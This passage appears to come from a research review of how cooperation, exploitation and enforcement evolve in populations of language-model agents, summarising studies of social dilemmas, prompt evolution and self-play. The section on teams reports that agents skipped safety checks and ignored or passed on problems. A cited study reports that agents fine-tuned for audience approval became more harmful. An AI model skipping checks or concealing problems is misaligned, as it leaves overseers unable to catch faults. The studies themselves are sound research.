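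*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models started with equal shares of the population, which then evolved over 1,000 steps of the replicator equation. The table gives the population's average payoff on a scale from 0 per cent, the payoff when everyone defects, to 100 per cent, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

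| | equal shares | after selection |
|---|---|---|
| no mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| a mediator that plays for agents who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| contracts with payments between agents | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, almost all the models defected, and selection removed GPT-4o, the only one that still cooperated often. With a mechanism, selection removed the models that cooperated least reliably. The figures after selection describe only step 1,000, but a population that kept swinging between cooperation and exploitation is unlikely to have been at its cooperative peak in every game at that step.

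One model doesn't always take over. In the public goods game with contracts, only three of the six models lost out. Models that always cooperate with one another earn the same, so selection doesn't keep their shares of the population stable. With repeated play, a finite population could therefore drift away from strategies that retaliate, as it does from tit for tat. Mediators and contracts reduce this danger because they apply the agreed consequences automatically, so no agent gains by leaving enforcement to others. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so cooperation still depends on the population's starting mix of strategies.

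### Takeovers in small populations

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a method that Willis and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model writes 25 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). The researcher converts the strategies into code and runs matches of 1,000 rounds between them. Each agent in a population of 12 has one attitude and draws a strategy of that kind for each match. The population changes through a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent.

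The first study covered four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models. It used one model to convert all their strategies into code, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison. Both studies used three prompt styles, giving 12 combinations of model and prompt per study. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of runs, out of 500 per combination, in which the aggressive attitude took over.

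| starting population | expected by chance | Western models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| four agents of each attitude | 33% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| the same, with 10% of moves reversed | 33% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| eight aggressive, two cooperative, two neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| the same, with 10% of moves reversed | 67% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Every run in these studies ends in a takeover, because the simulation stops once all 12 agents have the same attitude. The results therefore can't show a cycle or a lasting mixture.

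The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 Western combinations (nine according to the second study) and six of the 12 Chinese ones. The neutral attitude won most often in the rest. This difference means little, because cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate with each other almost all the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the simplest prompt, each won 49 per cent of runs, as expected if the winner was random once the aggressive agents had gone. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a second model convert a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, the cooperative attitude won most often in nine combinations instead of six.

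The published payoffs allow a partial test for a cycle. In all 24 combinations, aggressive strategies earned less against cooperative ones than cooperative strategies earned among themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest prompt, the averages were 1.89 and 2.98 points per round. A few aggressive agents could therefore spread in a cooperative population only by chance, so the cycle's step from cooperators to exploiters is missing. In 17 of the 24 combinations, cooperative strategies also earned more against aggressive ones than aggressive strategies earned among themselves, so a few cooperative agents could spread in an aggressive population.

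This is because these models usually write a conditional strategy when asked for a cooperative one. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated 99 per cent of the time with one another but only 30 per cent of the time with aggressive ones, so in this report's terms they are closer to enforcers than to cooperators. A test for the cycle would have to separate unconditional from retaliating strategies and keep adding new agents after a takeover. The payoffs above also come from matches without errors, and the table shows that errors remove much of the cooperative advantage.

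Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran longer-lived populations of 24 agents, mixing language models with ten classic strategies such as tit for tat. After each phase, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to whole agents. The language models almost always survived. In one tournament, Google's Gemini displaced all but one of its rivals. But the tournaments had only five phases each, which was too short for a cycle. A strategy that scored 10 per cent above average in every phase would only grow from two copies to about four over four updates. The classic strategies also did not include constant cooperation or constant defection.

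The selection process may affect the result. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Willis and colleagues later studied hundreds of agents under a different process, cultural evolution, and found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. He leaves open whether population size or the selection process explains why their findings differ from his.

### Prompts passed from one generation to the next

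Successful agents can also pass on advice. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donor game, in which agents can give resources to others, for ten generations. The higher-scoring half survived each generation and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those based on Gemini 1.5.

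These trends may not come from selection, because a language model that rewrites a strategy may tend to make it more generous, or more cautious, whether or not the original was successful. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added a control without selection to address this problem.

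The market contained 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their prompts. For 25 rounds, the agents solved arithmetic problems for pay. One version fined them for wrong answers. Another ignored mistakes but charged for every token, the unit of text that a model produces. Agents that ran out of money were replaced by new ones, whose prompts were rewritten copies of those used by the five most profitable survivors. In the control, two random agents left each round, and their replacements' prompts came from random parents. The agents never learned how the market paid them or how well they had done.

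| | accuracy, first to last round | tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| no selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the control were not statistically significant over ten runs, but they are large enough to matter. Accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, about half as much as in the market that fined mistakes. The control replaced more agents than that market, so it may overstate what rewriting contributed. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that selection explains both changes in the market that charged for tokens. In the market that fined mistakes, they conclude that it explains the higher accuracy, but they can't attribute the longer answers to it.

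In a policing game, a tendency like this would introduce some strategies more often than others. If a model that rewrites prompts often adds an instruction to check other agents' work, enforcers would keep appearing even where enforcement lowers their payoff. An observer could mistake their return for part of the cycle. Comparing the population with one whose parents are chosen at random would show how much of the return comes from payoffs.

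The token market also shows how enforcement might disappear by accident. Accuracy collapsed there even though nothing rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Across agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82. Checking logs and reporting exploiters also takes tokens, so an operator who charges agents for tokens would make enforcement more expensive, perhaps without intending to.

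Chance removed many prompts even without selection. In the control, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 original prompts still had descendants after 25 rounds. In the token market the average was 1.3, and in eight of ten runs the whole final population descended from one prompt. This resembles the loss of strategies in a finite pool, except that a rewrite can bring back a behaviour after every prompt that contained it has gone.

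### Whether language models police one another

The cycle also requires agents that will enforce cooperation at their own expense. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. A reward cost 1 token and gave its target 1, while a punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target.

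Llama 3.3 70B joined the sanctioning group 99.6 per cent of the time and contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than people had in the original experiment. But it hardly punished anyone, imposing 0.06 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 for people. No model imposed more than 0.88. Several early reasoning models cooperated less. OpenAI's o1-mini chose the sanctioning group only 28 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer.

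According to the cycle model, exploiters should spread in a population of generous contributors that rarely punish. The experiment didn't test this, because each group consisted of copies of the same model and nobody introduced an exploiter. Rewards might still deter an exploiter, who would miss out on them, but only if members kept giving them even when everyone but the exploiter contributed.

Two of the reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini-high, swung between contributing and free riding, the closest these experiments came to a cycle. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each of the two only once, and neither selection nor training changed the agents during the game. Across the models, use of the sanctioning group tended to rise and fall with contributions, whereas in the rock-paper-scissors cycle policing should start to decline while contributions are still high.

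In human experiments, the option to punish usually raises contributions. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no such effect in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. Groups of four played for ten rounds, with or without a stage in which players could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player. This stage lowered the models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it had raised people's by about 12 of 20 tokens.

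In the versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment, a pattern known as antisocial punishment. The 32-billion version, however, mostly punished low contributors. Almost none of the punishment was retaliation, as the correlation between being punished in one round and punishing in the next stayed between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo's program counted any answer it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

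The cycle could continue even though these agents don't respond to punishment. In the population model, fines lower exploiters' payoffs, which makes exploiters rarer without changing how any of them behaves. If a company retrained or replaced agents based on their results, punishment could therefore be effective even if the agents ignored it during a game. Which agents get fined matters more, because selection works against cooperation if the fines fall on high contributors.

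Agents can also punish by refusing to cooperate with a partner who has a bad reputation. An agent that always cooperates is a second-order free rider, because it leaves the punishing to others. Tewolde and colleagues gave models either a partner's recent history or that history plus the histories of the partner's earlier partners. In theory, the extra information helps an agent tell justified refusal from exploitation. The models recovered 32 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation with the shorter histories and 23 per cent with the longer ones, although results varied widely between games. They punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which weakens the incentive to build a good reputation.

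Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a setting in which agents could cooperate, exploit or enforce. The agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, can give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and vote on a harvesting rule. They also read how their peers have fared, so they can adopt successful behaviour without any change to their weights. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from peers can produce cooperation in several language models.

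Punishing earns no direct reward in this game, and such a reward would help enforcers spread among exploiters. Enforcers can benefit only if their punishments help to preserve the resource. The main measurements, how long the group lasts and how efficiently it harvests, don't show how many agents are cooperating, exploiting or enforcing. A run also ends when the resource collapses or the first agent starves, so a large shift towards exploitation would stop the simulation before enforcers could recover.

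### Checking less in a team

Enforcement in real work often means looking for problems and reporting them. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) finds that a team of agents that each received alignment training can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead. Agents in teams did less checking, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did.

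This may be a form of second-order free riding, since each agent does its own task and leaves the checking to the rest of the team. For a population to shift from enforcers to cooperators, however, agents that skip checks must also earn a higher reward, and that reward must affect which behaviour becomes more common. The team experiments examined how agents behave when they work together and did not track a population under selection. Both conditions could easily be met if a developer trained such agents on individual speed or cost.

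With a safety lead, checking becomes one agent's job, as it was for the separate inspectors in an earlier model, and the other agents can't gain an advantage over the lead by skipping checks. The cycle could then continue only if the lead became less careful during quiet periods.

### Cycling when the weights change

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, report that a language model can return to old behaviour during self-play. They studied a form of training that uses two copies of a model. The Challenger writes questions, mostly in mathematics, and the Solver answers each one several times. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common answer, the Challenger's reward for a question is

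min(s, 1 − s),

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which indicates that the question is difficult but not hopeless. The Solver then trains on the questions, taking its own most common answers as correct, and the process starts again.

In R-Zero, an existing method of this kind, the penalty compares a question only with others in the same batch. The Challenger can therefore return to an earlier type of question without losing reward. Li and colleagues call the result mode cycling. GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones and classified 71 per cent as repeats at first and 84 per cent later. A 4-billion-parameter Solver's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 before training to a peak of 49.1 after three iterations, then fell to 42.9 after five.

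Li and colleagues added a memory of past questions and penalised the Challenger for writing questions close to any of them, or to their average. They first had another model turn each question into a short program, so that questions were compared by the reasoning they required instead of their wording. They also mixed some old questions into the Solver's training so that it wouldn't forget them. Repeats fell from 59 to 53 per cent, and the Solver was still improving after five iterations, when it scored 52.6. Without the memory penalty and the old questions, it scored 49.6.

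The benefit of a longer memory is consistent with *Digital Red Queen*, where a longer history of opponents reduced cycling among programs. It also supports the view that designers can damp a cycle by adding the right mechanism to training. The penalty differs from an entropy reward, which depends only on how varied the current policy is, so a Challenger could earn that reward by writing varied questions in every batch and still repeat the same batch later.

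The evidence for a strict cycle is weaker. A high rate of repeats could mean that the Challenger rotates through several types of question, or that it keeps producing the same ones. Comparing each iteration with every earlier one would distinguish the two. In a rotation, similarity falls as the gap between iterations grows and then rises again at a regular interval. Five iterations, with 20 training steps in each, are too few to establish such an interval or to see whether it lengthens.

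The Challenger and the Solver also can't exploit a shared resource or fine each other, so a type of question recurs rather than a social strategy. Other researchers have changed models' weights in ways that bear on social behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2025 work by Tennant and colleagues and by Piche and colleagues on fine-tuning (further training) towards moral decisions. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by El and Zou, who fine-tuned agents to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting and found that harmful behaviour also increased. That result is closer to the spillover between traits discussed earlier than to cyclic dominance, because the agents were trained to win approval and the harmful behaviour was a side effect.
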